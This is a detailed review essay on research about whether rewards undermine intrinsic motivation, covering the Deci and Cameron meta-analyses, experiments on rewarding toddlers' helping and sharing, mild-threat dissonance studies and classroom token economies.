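Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan then published *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999), which covered 128 studies. They concentrated on tasks that people found interesting. They started with all rewards together, then separated praise from tangible rewards, then expected rewards from unexpected ones. Finally, they divided expected rewards by what a person had to do to get them:

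- **Engagement-contingent:** the person has to work on the activity. The Good Player award is an example.
- **Completion-contingent:** the person has to finish it, as when Deci paid $1 for each solved puzzle.
- **Performance-contingent:** the person has to do it well, for example by beating most other players.

All three reduced free-choice time. The review also reexamined the data behind the more favorable conclusion about rewards. Ryan and colleagues say it found incorrect numbers and misclassified studies.

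In *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (2001), Deci, Koestner and Ryan called the 1994 analysis seriously flawed and its conclusions incorrect. That same year, Cameron and Pierce, now with Katherine Banko, published a new meta-analysis that separated dull tasks from interesting ones. On dull tasks, rewards increased later free-choice time. On interesting tasks, praise increased it, while tangible rewards reduced it if people expected them and they depended only loosely on performance. Cameron, Banko and Pierce still concluded that rewards are not generally harmful.

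By this time the two sides agreed on more than their main conclusions suggest. Both found that praise usually increases interest, and that promising people a tangible reward just for doing an enjoyable activity reduces the time they later spend on it.

They still disagreed about rewards for doing well. Cameron and her colleagues found that such rewards left interest unchanged or increased it, while Deci and his colleagues found that they reduced free-choice time, though less than other promised rewards did. In 1996, Cameron and Pierce told teachers that they could prevent the harm by rewarding pupils for solving problems or completing work. But Deci had paid students for solving problems in 1971, and in the 1999 review, rewards for completing a task reduced free-choice time nearly as much as rewards for taking part.

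Ryan and colleagues think the 1999 review settled the matter. In a doctoral thesis at the University of Turku, *When Do Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Intrinsic Motivation?*, Lehtivuori (2023) found that researchers had still not reached a consensus. Lehtivuori did a new literature search and analyzed 142 randomized experiments from 125 published articles. The table compares the results with those from 1999. "Self-report" means people's own ratings of their interest or enjoyment.

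| Reward | Free choice, 1999 | Free choice, Lehtivuori | Self-report, 1999 | Self-report, Lehtivuori |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For doing the activity | −0.40 | −0.42 | −0.15 | −0.16 |
| For finishing it | −0.36 | −0.48 | −0.17 | Not significant |
| For doing it well | −0.28 | −0.24 | Not significant | +0.11 |
| Praise (positive feedback) | +0.33 | +0.33 | +0.31 | +0.26 |

In Lehtivuori's analysis, neither unexpected rewards (−0.04) nor rewards unconnected to the task (+0.10) had a significant effect on free-choice time. This fits the results for the children who received unexpected awards in 1973 and for the students Deci paid just to turn up. Lehtivuori's results closely match those of Deci, Koestner and Ryan in 1999, but the two analyses are not fully independent, because Lehtivuori followed the same steps and must have included many of the same experiments. Still, the match makes it unlikely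 that simple errors in the 1999 calculations explain the pattern.

### What an effect of −0.40 means

The 1999 figure for engagement-contingent rewards, −0.40, means that people who had received such a reward spent, on average, 0.4 standard deviations less time on the activity than people who had not. For example, if unrewarded people spent an average of four minutes of an eight-minute break on a puzzle, with a standard deviation of two minutes, rewarded people would spend about 48 seconds less.

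Most people in the two groups would still behave much alike. If the times followed a bell curve, the average rewarded person would spend less time on the puzzle than about 66% of the unrewarded people. Pick one person at random from each group, and the unrewarded one would spend longer on the puzzle about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 times if the reward had no effect. (Real free-choice times are often lumpier than a bell curve, because some people ignore the activity entirely and others never put it down.)

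That is a modest effect, and it is hard to detect in a small experiment. A researcher needs about 100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. Deci's puzzle experiment had 12 in each group, which gives a chance of about 15%.

An average of −0.40 also doesn't mean that every reward of this type has a negative effect of 0.4 standard deviations. Cameron and Pierce cite an experiment by Michael Ross in which a more conspicuous reward reduced interest more, and one by Vonnie McLoyd in which a promised reward increased interest in a less interesting task. In a third experiment, an unattractive reward reduced interest and an attractive one did not. This counts slightly against the idea that people lose interest because the reward is enough to explain what they did, since an attractive reward would explain it better. But Cameron and Pierce acknowledge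 that only one or two studies had tested each of these factors in a comparable way.

### Praise

Praise is the clearest exception to the finding that rewards reduce interest. It increased free-choice time and self-reported interest in both the 1999 review and Lehtivuori's. In most of these experiments, praise meant telling people they had done well at a puzzle or game, so it gave them information about their skill.

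Parents' praise is often controlling too. Ryan and colleagues cite a 1983 experiment in which only informational praise increased interest. There was little evidence for the distinction between controlling and informational praise when the two sides were arguing in the 1990s. Cameron and Pierce left it out of their meta-analysis because only one or two studies addressed it, and most of the research lacked a no-feedback group. They add that Tang and Hall tested it and found no significant effect for either kind of praise.

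### Children and college students

Most of the early experiments used young children or college students. In the 1999 review, tangible rewards tended to reduce children's interest more than students', and praise tended to increase it less. The average effect of praise on free-choice time was 0.43 for college students and 0.11 for children, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Lehtivuori also found that the effect of praise on free-choice time depended on age.

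These results are unhelpful for preschool teachers. Prizes are the rewards most likely to backfire, especially with young children, and praise, the obvious alternative, helps young children less than it helps students. Young children may feel more controlled by an adult's praise, or may care less about how skilled they are at a puzzle. The averages can't distinguish between these explanations. Age may also not be the only reason for the difference, because the children and students did different activities for different prizes.

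### What people say about their interest

Tangible rewards have less effect on how interesting people say an activity is than on how long they choose to spend on it. In the 1999 review, engagement-contingent rewards reduced self-reported interest by 0.15 and free-choice time by 0.40. Lehtivuori found no convincing evidence that rewards in general raise or lower self-reported interest. People rewarded for doing well said they found the activity slightly more interesting, but they spent less time on it.

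People's ratings of an activity may not match what they choose to do, for several possible reasons. They may rate it highly out of politeness, or because they are pleased to have won something. They may leave a puzzle alone for reasons unrelated to how much they like it, such as having already done plenty of puzzles. They may also like an activity without wanting to do it now, so a student could honestly say that the puzzles were fun and still pick up a magazine.

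According to self-perception theory, people who are paid to do a puzzle come to believe that they did it only for the money. If so, they should report less interest in it. Their reported interest does fall a little, but less than the free-choice effect would suggest. Researchers who rely on free-choice time alone have to assume that it measures interest. Self-reports are accurate only if people know how interested they are and say so.

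Workplace research relies heavily on self-reports, which may be one reason its results look milder. Lehtivuori combined 42 samples of employees and found no significant overall link between rewards and intrinsic motivation. For performance pay, the correlation was 0.05 but varied greatly between studies. It was −0.10 when employees saw the pay as more controlling than informative. These studies were observational, so they cannot show whether pay changed anyone's motivation.

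### Replication and publication bias

Neither Deci's puzzle experiment nor the Good Player experiment appears to have been replicated in a large preregistered study, in which researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses and analysis before they see the data. This is surprising given how often textbooks and popular books retell both experiments.

Researchers have directly replicated Deci's experiment, again with 24 undergraduates, puzzles, a monetary reward and secret observation during free periods. Both the paid and the unpaid students lost interest over the sessions, individuals varied greatly, and the results did not support overjustification. But an experiment this small would usually miss a real effect of 0.4, so neither this result nor Deci's is strong evidence.

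In a 2010 brain-imaging experiment by Kou Murayama and colleagues, participants in Japan played a game in which they tried to stop a stopwatch at the right moment. Some knew they would earn money for each success, while the others received a comparable amount as a surprise. According to Ryan and colleagues, the participants who had expected the money later played less in free periods. When they played again without pay, they also showed less activity than the others in the anterior striatum and midbrain, areas that respond to reward.

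Another team tried and failed to replicate and extend this study. Di Domenico and Ryan, in *The Emerging Neuroscience of Intrinsic Motivation* (2017), discount the failure because participants may never have enjoyed the task, which was telling pictures apart, and because the team did not measure free-choice time. Both points are reasonable, but when nobody has agreed beforehand on what a fair test would be, either side can easily explain away an unwelcome result.

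Publication bias may also have inflated the averages. Journals have tended to prefer striking results, so a small experiment that happened to find a large effect would have been more likely to be published than one that found nothing. Cameron, Banko and Pierce included many unpublished doctoral dissertations, which are less likely to have been selected for their results. Lehtivuori used only published articles, so that meta-analysis is more exposed to the bias. The estimates for engagement-contingent rewards have barely changed since 1999, but the same bias could have affected all of them.

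Publication bias could not as easily produce the whole pattern. Journals would have had to favor experiments in which promised prizes reduced interest, praise increased it and surprise prizes did nothing. This is possible, because cognitive evaluation theory predicts all these results, and researchers who believed it may have been more willing to publish them. But Cameron and her colleagues, who rejected that theory, found much the same pattern for praise and promised prizes.

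Newer reviews have not settled the question. Bardach and Murayama report that some studies find that rewards increase students' motivation, while others find that they undermine it. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a recent review about treatments for autism and related conditions, still takes its main estimate of the effect from the 1999 meta-analysis of 128 studies. It adds that later syntheses found that incentives and intrinsic motivation together predict how well people perform. That finding is compatible with overjustification, which concerns what people do after the incentives are removed.

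### Drawing is not sharing

*When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* points out that nearly all of these experiments measure how long people persist at simple tasks such as puzzles or drawing. The follow-up usually comes within minutes, though in the Good Player experiment it came after a week or two. Almost none of this research shows whether children were still avoiding the markers a year later.

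These experiments meet some of the conditions for testing internalization, because the rewards have stopped and people believe that nobody is watching, or at least that nobody minds what they do. But the experiments measure interest in a pastime, and a girl can value sharing without enjoying it. A promised sticker could make sharing less fun without weakening her belief that everyone should get a turn. The time she spends playing with markers would not show whether the sticker had weakened that belief.

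## Experiments on rewarding children for helping, sharing and self-restraint

Psychologists have also adapted the marker experiment to study kind acts instead of drawing. They reward a child for helping or sharing, stop the rewards, and count how often the child helps or shares afterward. Other experiments use no prizes and vary what an adult says about a child's kindness, how much choice the child has, or how severe a threat the adult uses to keep the child away from a toy. Helping, sharing and self-restraint are closer to values than drawing is, but most of the samples are small and most of the follow-ups take place during the same visit.

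### Helping at 20 months

In *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* (2008), Warneken and Tomasello tested 36 German children. An experimenter sat at a desk, dropped a pen or a clothespin, and reached for it without success. A child could help by picking it up and handing it over.

Twelve children were randomly assigned to each of three groups. In the reward group, the experimenter held out a small cube while reaching for the object, and gave it to the child in exchange, saying "For this, you get a cube." The children had already seen that dropping a cube into a special machine made the machine jingle. In the praise group, the experimenter thanked the child and said that the help was really nice. In the neutral group, she took the object and went on working.

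Once a child had helped five times, the experimenter stopped giving rewards and praise. The experimenter then dropped nine more objects, one at a time, while a toy that lit up and played tunes stood in the opposite corner. In about three-quarters of these trials, the child was playing with the toy just before the object fell, so had to leave it to help.

Children from the neutral group helped in 89% of their nine trials and praised children in 81%, but rewarded children helped in only 53%. The cubes had not increased helping while children were receiving them, either. Rewarded children needed an average of 6.2 trials to help five times, and children in the neutral group needed 6.1.

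Warneken and Tomasello treat this as overjustification, at an age when children can hardly be reasoning about the causes of their own behavior. They suggest that a child who is offered rewards may come to see helping as a means to something better. As in the marker experiment, though, the children may just have been waiting for the next offer. A toddler who had learned to expect a cube for handing over a pen might still have helped her father find his keys that evening, but nobody tested the children with a different adult or on a different day. Also, 10 of the 12 rewarded children kept helping at least some of the time.

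Because each group had only 12 children, the size of the effect is also very uncertain. The published averages and test statistic imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13 to 59 percentage points for the gap between the reward and neutral groups. Given how much the children varied, a gap below about 23 points would not have been statistically significant, so the result may well overstate the effect. The observed gap is about 1.3 standard deviations, three times the average harm that the meta-analyses found for promised rewards.

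### A replication in Medellín

*Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas* (Zapata Ramírez, 2024), a student thesis from the University of Antioquia in Colombia, repeated the experiment with 51 four-year-olds at five children's centers in Medellín. The procedure was much the same, but the reward was play money. Forty-eight of the children helped often enough to reach the second phase.

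The drop in helping did not appear. All 18 rewarded children helped in all nine trials, as did 13 of the 14 praised children and 15 of the 16 who received nothing.

If rewards had reduced helping as much in Medellín as in Germany, some of those 18 children would surely have left a pen on the floor. The result is therefore evidence against a large effect under these conditions, but weaker evidence that the play money had no effect on the children's motives. When nearly every child helps every time, the task may be so easy that even a child who has lost some of her wish to help still does it. Warneken and Tomasello had added the musical toys because they had met this problem in pilot tests. The children in Medellín had three instruments beside them throughout, but eight of the 48 never touched one.

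The two experiments also differed in ways that matter for the theories. The German experimenter showed the cube before the child helped, while the Colombian one brought out the play money afterward. The Colombian children could guess after the first note or two that more would follow, but nobody offered them any in advance. It is also unclear how much they wanted the play money. Zapata Ramírez suggests another explanation, that four-year-olds have more experience of helping than toddlers and have absorbed more of the norms around it. That is plausible, but experiments with older children have found a drop.

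### Sharing at a cost

In *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds*, Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2016) studied sharing that required children to give something up. In the first of two studies, 48 three-year-olds each played with a hand puppet operated by an adult. Child and puppet pulled a rope together to release four marbles, which they used to feed toy monsters. The apparatus then started sending three marbles to the child and only one to the puppet, apparently by accident, and the puppet hinted that it wanted one more or asked for it.

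For 16 of the children, the puppet offered a gift for sharing, such as a balloon or a rubber bracelet. It praised another 16 when they shared and gave the rest no particular response. After three rounds the gifts and praise ended, and the researchers watched what the children did in three situations:

- **More marbles:** the same game, with the same unfair split.
- **Dice:** an adult simply handed three dice to the child and one to the puppet.
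- **Stickers:** the child got six stickers, the puppet got an empty box, and the child could share or not.

Rewarded children shared marbles less often than children in the praise or neutral groups. No rewarded child shared any dice, although sharing dice was rare in every group, at 17% of trials overall. Five of the 16 rewarded children shared no stickers, compared with one praised child and none in the neutral group.

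To make it clear that the gifts were over, the puppet in this study said it would not give another one, even though a box full of gifts was in plain view. A child could reasonably have decided that the puppet was stingy and deserved no marbles. So Ulber and colleagues ran a second study with 48 new children. This time the experimenter gave the gifts and praise and then left the room, and the puppet behaved the same way toward every child.

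The second study's results were weaker. Rewarded children still tended to share fewer marbles, but chance alone would produce differences this large between the groups about 7 or 8 times in 100. They shared less with the dice. With the stickers, the three groups gave away similar numbers, around two each, but rewarded children waited for an average of 2.9 increasingly pointed prompts from the puppet, against 1.3 for the neutral group and 0.9 for the praised children. Ulber and colleagues pooled the two studies and found that rewarded children clearly shared less with the marbles and dice. The children's annoyance with the puppet therefore seems not to fully explain the first study's results, though it may have contributed.

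The dice and stickers are the most interesting part of this work because nobody had ever rewarded the children for sharing either one, yet something they had learned with the marbles carried over. However, this was only a few minutes later and with the same puppet.

Both German experiments also have a selection problem, because the researchers kept only the children who had helped five times or shared in all three rounds. A reluctant child might meet that requirement because of the gifts, then stop when the gifts did. A reluctant child in the neutral group would be excluded, so the children left in that group would be more willing to help or share. This could produce a gap even if the gifts changed nobody's motives. It can't have mattered much among the toddlers, because of those who helped a few times but not often enough, two came from the neutral group, two from the praise group and one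 from the reward group. Ulber and colleagues excluded four children from one study and five from the other for failing to share, which could account for some of the difference but probably not all of it.

### School-age children and their mothers

When Warneken and Tomasello published their experiment, the only earlier evidence that rewards undermine altruism came from a 1989 study by Richard Fabes and colleagues. The children in the 1989 study were much older, between about 6 and 12. They sorted colored paper for sick children in a hospital, and some expected a small toy for doing so. They could then keep sorting during a free period. According to Dewar (2020), the children who had received toys spent less time sorting and got less done.

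The researchers also asked the mothers for their views on rewards. As Zapata Ramírez describes the results, children whose mothers approved of using rewards sorted less after receiving a toy, while the toy made little difference to children whose mothers disapproved. Fabes and colleagues thought that children's experience at home had taught them how to respond to rewards. Perhaps a child who often works for prizes learns that the job is finished when the prizes stop. But the study did not randomly assign the mothers' views, so other differences between families could explain the result. Mothers who favor rewards may use them because their children are less willing to help, or may differ from other mothers in discipline, income or patience.

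According to Dewar, nobody mentioned the hospital during the free period, which makes the study harder to interpret. Sorting paper is dull, and a child who kept at it may have been thinking of the patients or just filling time. The result is somewhere between a measure of helping and the older free-choice measure of interest.

### What children conclude about themselves

If rewards do harm because of what children infer from them, what adults say to children might help. Alfie Kohn (2015), a writer who has campaigned against rewards for decades, cites a study in which second and third graders either received rewards for donating to another child or paid fines for not helping. He reports that these children were less likely than others to say they had acted because they wanted to help. This is what self-perception theory predicts. On its own, though, the finding shows only how children explain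 their behavior, and a child who says "I did it for the prize" may just be telling the truth.

In 1980, Joan Grusec and Erica Redler tried to change the inference directly. Children won something in a game and donated part of it to poor children. An adult then told them either that donating was a nice thing to do or that they were nice, helpful people. Ulber and colleagues report that children who received either kind of praise later donated more than those who received no response. Among eight-year-olds, praise for character also carried over to other kinds of generosity better than praise for the act. Five-year-olds did not show this difference, probably because children that young do not yet think of people as having stable traits. Telling a four-year-old "You're such a generous girl" may therefore do no more than praising the act to make her generous in other ways.

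Christopher Bryan, Allison Master and Gregory Walton (2014) found that younger children could still respond to a hint about identity. In the two experiments in *"Helping" Versus "Being a Helper"*, an adult talked to 149 children aged three to six about either helping or being a helper. The children then had four chances to interrupt their play and help. Those who had heard about being a helper helped more than those who had heard about helping, even when a different adult needed the help. Children who had heard about helping helped no more than those who had heard no mention of it.

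*Asking Children to "Be Helpers" Can Backfire After Setbacks* (2020), by Emily Foster-Hanson and colleagues, describes a drawback of using the noun. The researchers tested 139 children aged four and five. In the first study, the children acted out attempts to help, some of which went wrong, such as spilling milk while pouring it. After these failures, children who had been asked to "be helpers" had more negative attitudes than children who had been asked "to help". In the second study, children asked to "be helpers" were less likely to help after they ran into real difficulties. A child asked to be a helper may wonder, after spilling the milk, whether she is one. Young children often make such mistakes, so this is a serious limitation for a technique meant for kindergartens.

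Both wording experiments lasted a single session, so they show that a word can shift behavior for a few minutes, but not that using nouns has a lasting effect on children's character.

### Giving up a sticker by choice

Chernyak and Kushnir (2013), in *Giving Preschoolers Choice Increases Sharing Behavior*, relied on the children to learn something about themselves from their own actions. They introduced 72 three- and four-year-olds to Doggie, a sad puppet, and brought out one star sticker. A third of the children could keep the sticker or give it to Doggie, another third could give it to Doggie or let the experimenter put it away, and the last third had to give it to Doggie. Nearly all the children in the second and third groups gave it up, as did 19 of the 24 who could have kept it.

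Each child then met Ellie, another sad puppet, and got three new stickers to keep or share. Of the 19 children who had given up a sticker they could have kept, 74% gave Ellie two or three. Significantly fewer did so in the other two groups. Having a choice was not enough to increase sharing, since children who chose between giving the sticker to Doggie and putting it away were no more generous than those who followed instructions.

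The 74% figure excludes the five children who kept the sticker. Excluding the least generous fifth of any group makes the rest look more generous, so Chernyak and Kushnir repeated the analysis with everyone included and got nearly identical results.

Two follow-up experiments ruled out some rival explanations. In one, 24 children chose between playing with a sticker immediately and saving it to take home. Almost all of them saved it, but this practice at self-restraint did not make them as generous to Ellie. In the other, 48 children could give Doggie either an attractive toy frog or a torn scrap of paper. Two-thirds of those who gave up the frog later gave Ellie most of their stickers, a significantly higher proportion than among those who gave up the paper. Both groups had given something away, so repeating the act of giving can't explain the difference.

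Chernyak and Kushnir doubt that children this young conclude "I am the type of person who shares." They suggest that a child may learn something more modest, such as that she is able to share or prefers to. This fits the self-perception account of the sticker chart, but no child in these experiments received a prize for sharing, so applying the findings to rewards is an extrapolation. The experimenter said "Good job!" to every child after the first choice and stayed for the second.

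### Mild and severe threats

Much of the case for using the least pressure that works comes from experiments with forbidden toys. These experiments used threats rather than rewards, but they have an advantage over most studies of prizes because the children obeyed about equally well under mild and severe threats.

Aronson and Carlsmith (1963), in *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior*, tested 22 children at the Harvard Preschool, aged about four. Each child ranked five toys by choosing between them two at a time. The experimenter, whom the children knew well by then, put the second-favorite toy on a table and said he had to leave for a few minutes, and that the child could play with anything except that toy. In the mild version of the threat, he said he would be annoyed if the child played with it. In the severe version, he said he would be very angry,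 would take all his toys home and never come back, and would think the child was just a baby.

The experimenter watched through a one-way mirror for ten minutes. One or two children touched the forbidden toy, but none played with it. When he returned, the children ranked the toys again. Every child went through both versions, about 45 days apart. Half of them also did a third session, in which the experimenter made no threat and took the toy away with him.

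| Condition | Liked the toy less | No change | Liked the toy more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild threat | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Severe threat | 0 | 8 | 14 |
| No threat, toy removed | 0 | 4 | 7 |

In the third session, nobody threatened the children, yet the toy gained as much appeal as it had under the severe threat, perhaps because the children had grown tired of the other four. So the severe threat doesn't seem to have made the toy more attractive. The unusual effect came from the mild threat, and Aronson and Carlsmith explained it by dissonance, which a child could relieve by deciding that the toy wasn't so appealing.

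Even so, most of the children did not come to like the toy less after a mild threat. When they ranked the toy again 45 days later, at the start of their second visit, five of 11 ranked it lower after a mild threat and two of 11 after a severe one, a difference far too small to rule out chance. Aronson and Carlsmith hoped that mild threats might help to form "a system of values in children", for example by making them disapprove of aggression. But they measured preferences among toys, and a child can come to like a toy tank less without acquiring any principle about tanks.

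Jonathan Freedman measured conduct over a longer period in *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance* (1965). He forbade boys to play with a very desirable toy robot, under either a mild or a severe threat, and left them alone with it. Nearly all of them obeyed. Several weeks later, with the threat gone, they had another chance to play with the robot. Most of the boys who had obeyed the severe threat now played with it, while most who had obeyed the mild one did not. In another version, Freedman stayed in the room during the original ban, so the boys had little temptation to resist. The severity of the threat then made no such difference, which suggests that the effect depended on resisting the robot and not just on hearing the threat.

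This is probably the best evidence in the area that lighter pressure can affect children's behavior for longer. It also has a behaviorist explanation. On this account, the boys under severe threat stayed away from the robot because they feared an angry adult, and once he was gone they had nothing to fear. A mild warning depends less on his anger, so his absence changes less. Both accounts predict the same behavior, but only the dissonance account requires that the boys changed their minds about the robot.

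### Choice and dissonance in nearly 5,000 students

Neither toy experiment appears to have had a large preregistered replication. A related claim about dissonance has had one, and it failed.

From the 1960s on, dissonance researchers came to think that people change their attitudes to match their behavior only when they feel they chose that behavior. In the usual test, called induced compliance, students write an essay against their own opinion. Researchers tell some students that they are free to refuse and simply instruct the others to write. Those told they can refuse have less of an excuse for writing, so they should feel more dissonance and move further toward the essay's view.

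David Vaidis, Willem Sleegers and colleagues tested this in 2024 with almost 5,000 students in 19 countries, using the same procedure in each, based on a 1983 experiment. *Cognitive Dissonance*, a textbook chapter by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, including Vaidis, describes the results. One group of students freely agreed to write in favor of higher tuition fees, another had to, and a third freely wrote about a neutral topic. Both groups that wrote about fees moved about one point toward the essay's position on a nine-point scale. The difference between these two groups was below 0.05 standard deviations on every measure, although the study was large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the effect it was designed to detect.

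Students who wrote on the neutral topic changed less, so writing the essay did have an effect. In an exploratory analysis, the students who argued against their own view also reported more discomfort and inner conflict than the neutral group, so dissonance may have contributed. But people may also persuade themselves simply by composing arguments for higher fees, whether or not they feel discomfort.

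Pauer, Linne and Erb soon reanalyzed the data and found that students who felt they had more choice did change their attitudes more, whichever group they were in. They and Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones also suggested that the procedure no longer works because people now click to accept cookies all day and hardly notice being told they are free to refuse. Sleegers and colleagues replied that nobody had derived these explanations from the theory beforehand.

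The reanalysis is suggestive, but it loses the benefit of random assignment. A student who has come to favor higher fees may remember writing the essay willingly because her attitude changed. The cookie argument could be true, and an experiment on a similar scale could test it with a stronger form of choice specified in advance. Until then, the most reasonable conclusion is that the standard instruction about choice has little or no effect on attitudes.

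The replication varied choice, while the toy experiments varied the severity of a threat, so it is unclear how much of this carries over to four-year-olds. A researcher's instruction to write an essay is mild pressure, and nobody threatened to be very angry with the students. If even mild pressure leaves people with too little excuse for arguing against their own view, dissonance would explain why both groups of students changed theirs, and the toy results could still hold. The children also composed no arguments, so self-persuasion through writing cannot explain why the mild threat lowered their liking for the toy.

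The replication weakens the general reasoning more. Dissonance theorists explained both literatures in the same way, and one of the main findings behind that explanation has now failed to replicate. Decades of smaller experiments can evidently agree on an effect that a very large one fails to find, so an experiment with 22 preschoolers deserves no more trust than those did. Chernyak and Kushnir's work is closer to the replication in one respect, because one of their experiments compared children who chose to give with children who had to. But they found that choice mattered only when it involved a sacrifice for the child, and they measured sharing instead of opinions.

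### Scoring the experiments against the four tests

The table compares the main experiments on the four conditions in which mere compliance should fail. A dash means that the experimenters did not test the condition, or did not test it clearly.

| Experiment | After the reward or threat ends | New situation | Nobody watching | Temptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warneken and Tomasello, 20 months | Less helping after rewards | — | — | Less willing to leave a toy after rewards |
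| Zapata Ramírez, age 4 | No drop | — | — | No drop, but easy task |
| Ulber and colleagues, age 3 | Less sharing after rewards; weaker in second study | Fewer dice; stickers mixed | — | Sharing cost the child marbles or stickers |
| Fabes and colleagues, ages 6–12 | Less sorting after rewards | — | — | — |
| Grusec and Redler, ages 5–8 | More giving after praise | Praise for character better at age 8 | — | Giving cost the child winnings |
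| Chernyak and Kushnir, ages 3–4 | No reward used | More sharing with a new puppet after a costly choice | — | Sharing cost the child stickers |
| Aronson and Carlsmith, age 4 | Toy less attractive after mild threat; unclear at 45 days | — | All obeyed, under both threats | All resisted, under both threats |
| Freedman, school-age boys | Less play after mild threat, weeks later | — | Nearly all obeyed | Nearly all resisted |

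Almost none of these experiments measured how children behave unsupervised, and none measured kindness that way. Ulber and colleagues sent the main experimenter out of the room, but the puppet still sat across from the child, looking at the marbles. The toy experiments did leave children alone, but those given a mild threat obeyed as well as those given a severe one, and the groups differed only later.

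Most of the results show that promising children prizes for kind acts can make those acts less frequent once the prizes stop, at least for a few minutes and with the same people. Praise didn't have this effect in the German experiments. It didn't clearly increase helping or sharing either, but most of the children in the neutral groups were already helping and sharing, so there was little room for improvement.

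The high rate of helping before any reward limits what parents can learn from these experiments. A child who already picks up a stranger's pen nine times in ten doesn't need a reward to do it. Warneken and Tomasello, like Ulber and colleagues, say that rewards might work differently for children who have little inclination to help or are too shy to try, but their designs could not test this. Five of the German toddlers walked freely about the room but never handed the experimenter anything. Parents of such children would be the most tempted to try a reward, but these five never earned a cube as a reward because they never helped, and they took no part in the second half of the experiment.

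## Reward programs in homes, clinics and schools

Reward programs are usually for reluctant children like those five toddlers. Therapists and teachers introduce points and prizes when a child hits, shouts or won't do her work, so these programs show what rewards do when there is little good behavior to undermine. They also run for weeks or years instead of a single visit. But the effect of the rewards is harder to measure, because most programs also use praise, clear rules and penalties, and the adult who rates the child's behavior is often the one handing out the rewards.

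### How a token economy works

The psychologists Teodoro Ayllon and Nathan Azrin set up the first program called a token economy in 1961, on a ward for long-term psychiatric patients at Anna State Hospital in Illinois. Patients earned tokens for looking after themselves and doing jobs around the ward. They could spend the tokens on activities they often chose when free to do as they liked (Ayllon and Azrin, 1965, *The measurement and reinforcement of behavior of psychotics*). The tokens gave patients an immediate reward for their work when the treat itself came later.

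Teachers later brought the method into classrooms. Allen and Kupfer, in *Token Reinforcement*, describe such programs as three linked schedules, which govern how people earn tokens, when they can exchange them, and what the tokens buy. To set one up, a teacher would go through roughly these steps:

1. **Choose a behavior that anyone could count.** "Raises her hand before speaking" will do, but "is respectful" won't, because two adults would disagree about when to pay.
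2. **Decide what earns a token.** Special education teachers often give one token for each correct act. In ordinary classrooms, a pupil more often earns a point for getting through a set period, such as ten minutes, without breaking a rule.
3. **Set the prices.** Three or five tokens might buy a snack, a small toy or extra time at a favorite activity.
4. **Fix the time of exchange,** usually the end of the lesson or the day.
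5. **Fade the program.** The teacher makes the child wait longer for each token or raises the prices.

Some programs also fine children tokens for misbehavior, which behavior analysts call response cost.

Some parents run similar programs at home. In *Teaching kids about money* (2017), an online discussion that Adam Naor started, one parent described a sticker chart in which each sticker was worth $5 toward anything the children wanted to buy. A sugary treat cost half a sticker, and the children could go one sticker into debt. The parent credited the chart with ending the family's screaming fights in the morning, and reported that things "got really bad" when it lapsed. A few weeks later, the children were sometimes ignoring the chart and still behaving fairly well. One family's experience can't explain why behavior worsened in one case and held up in the other, but researchers have been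 trying to predict both outcomes since the 1960s.

Ayllon and Azrin ran six experiments on their ward. In each, the patients did much less of the rewarded behavior when the reinforcement stopped, and more again as soon as it came back. In one, the staff gave patients as many tokens as before, whether or not they worked, and the work largely stopped. This is good evidence that the patients had been working to earn the tokens.

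The collapse in work when the rewards stopped is also evidence that the patients had not internalized the work. Skinner recommended this kind of test, in which rewards are turned on and off, and it counts as a success when the behavior collapses without them. A patient who had come to care about a clean ward and kept sweeping without rewards would have weakened the result.

### Do the gains last when the tokens stop?

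Token programs are very effective by the usual measure while they are running. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Token Economy Practices in K-5 Educational Settings* (2021) covers 24 studies of pupils from kindergarten to fifth grade. It compares behavior during each program with behavior before it. A study scores 1 if every observation with tokens is better than every observation without them, and around 0 if the two sets are thoroughly mixed. The average score was 0.83 in ordinary classrooms and 0.87 in special education.

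These scores measure how consistently behavior changed more than how much it changed. A boy who always called out ten times an hour and now always calls out nine times would score a perfect 1.

Randomized trials show more modest effects. Veenman, Luman and Oosterlaan (2018), in *Efficacy of behavioral classroom programs in primary school*, combined 19 trials with 18,094 children. The programs were broader than token economies, and some included work with parents. They reduced teacher-rated disruptive behavior by 0.20 standard deviations and increased the time that observers saw children spend on their work by 0.39 standard deviations. If ratings followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.20 would mean that the average child in a program was less disruptive than about 58% of the children outside one.

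The two sets of figures measure different things. The token studies mostly counted the behavior that earned tokens, in the room where it earned them. The trials compared children in a program with children outside it, and many of these children probably already behaved well.

The token studies also have weaknesses. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* cites an evaluation that did not class token economies as a best practice because the research was too weak. In *Token Economy*, Ivy, Meindl and colleagues (2017) found that only 18 of 96 articles described all the main parts of the program well enough for someone else to repeat it.

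Alan Kazdin, a clinical psychologist who later ran a parenting clinic at Yale, reviewed the first decade of token economies with Richard Bootzin in 1972. They found that behavior usually returned to about its old level when the tokens stopped, and that improvements seldom carried over to places where nobody gave tokens. Like Stokes, they advised designers to plan for both problems. In a second review ten years later, Kazdin saw real progress in making gains last, but he worried about whether ordinary staff would run the programs properly.

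Kazdin and Rita Polster tested one remedy, which was to reward the behavior only some of the time. They first gave tokens to two withdrawn men with intellectual disabilities whenever they talked to their co-workers. Both men talked more, and both stopped when the tokens ended. The researchers then brought the tokens back, rewarding one man every time and the other only some of the time. When the tokens ended again, the man who had been rewarded every time stopped talking to his co-workers, while the other continued for the remaining weeks of the study. With only one man in each condition, this is weak evidence, but it is what operant theory predicts.

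By 2022, researchers had published at least 37 studies of ways to make gains outlast a token economy. The most successful programs combined several methods. Typically they gradually gave fewer tokens while shifting control of the behavior to something that would remain after the program ended, such as praise from other people or the child's own record of how she was doing. Few studies have compared the methods directly, so it is hard to say which of them make the gains last.

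Few teachers seem to use any of them. Only one of the 24 classroom studies systematically faded its tokens. That study still had a large effect, so fading doesn't necessarily weaken a program.

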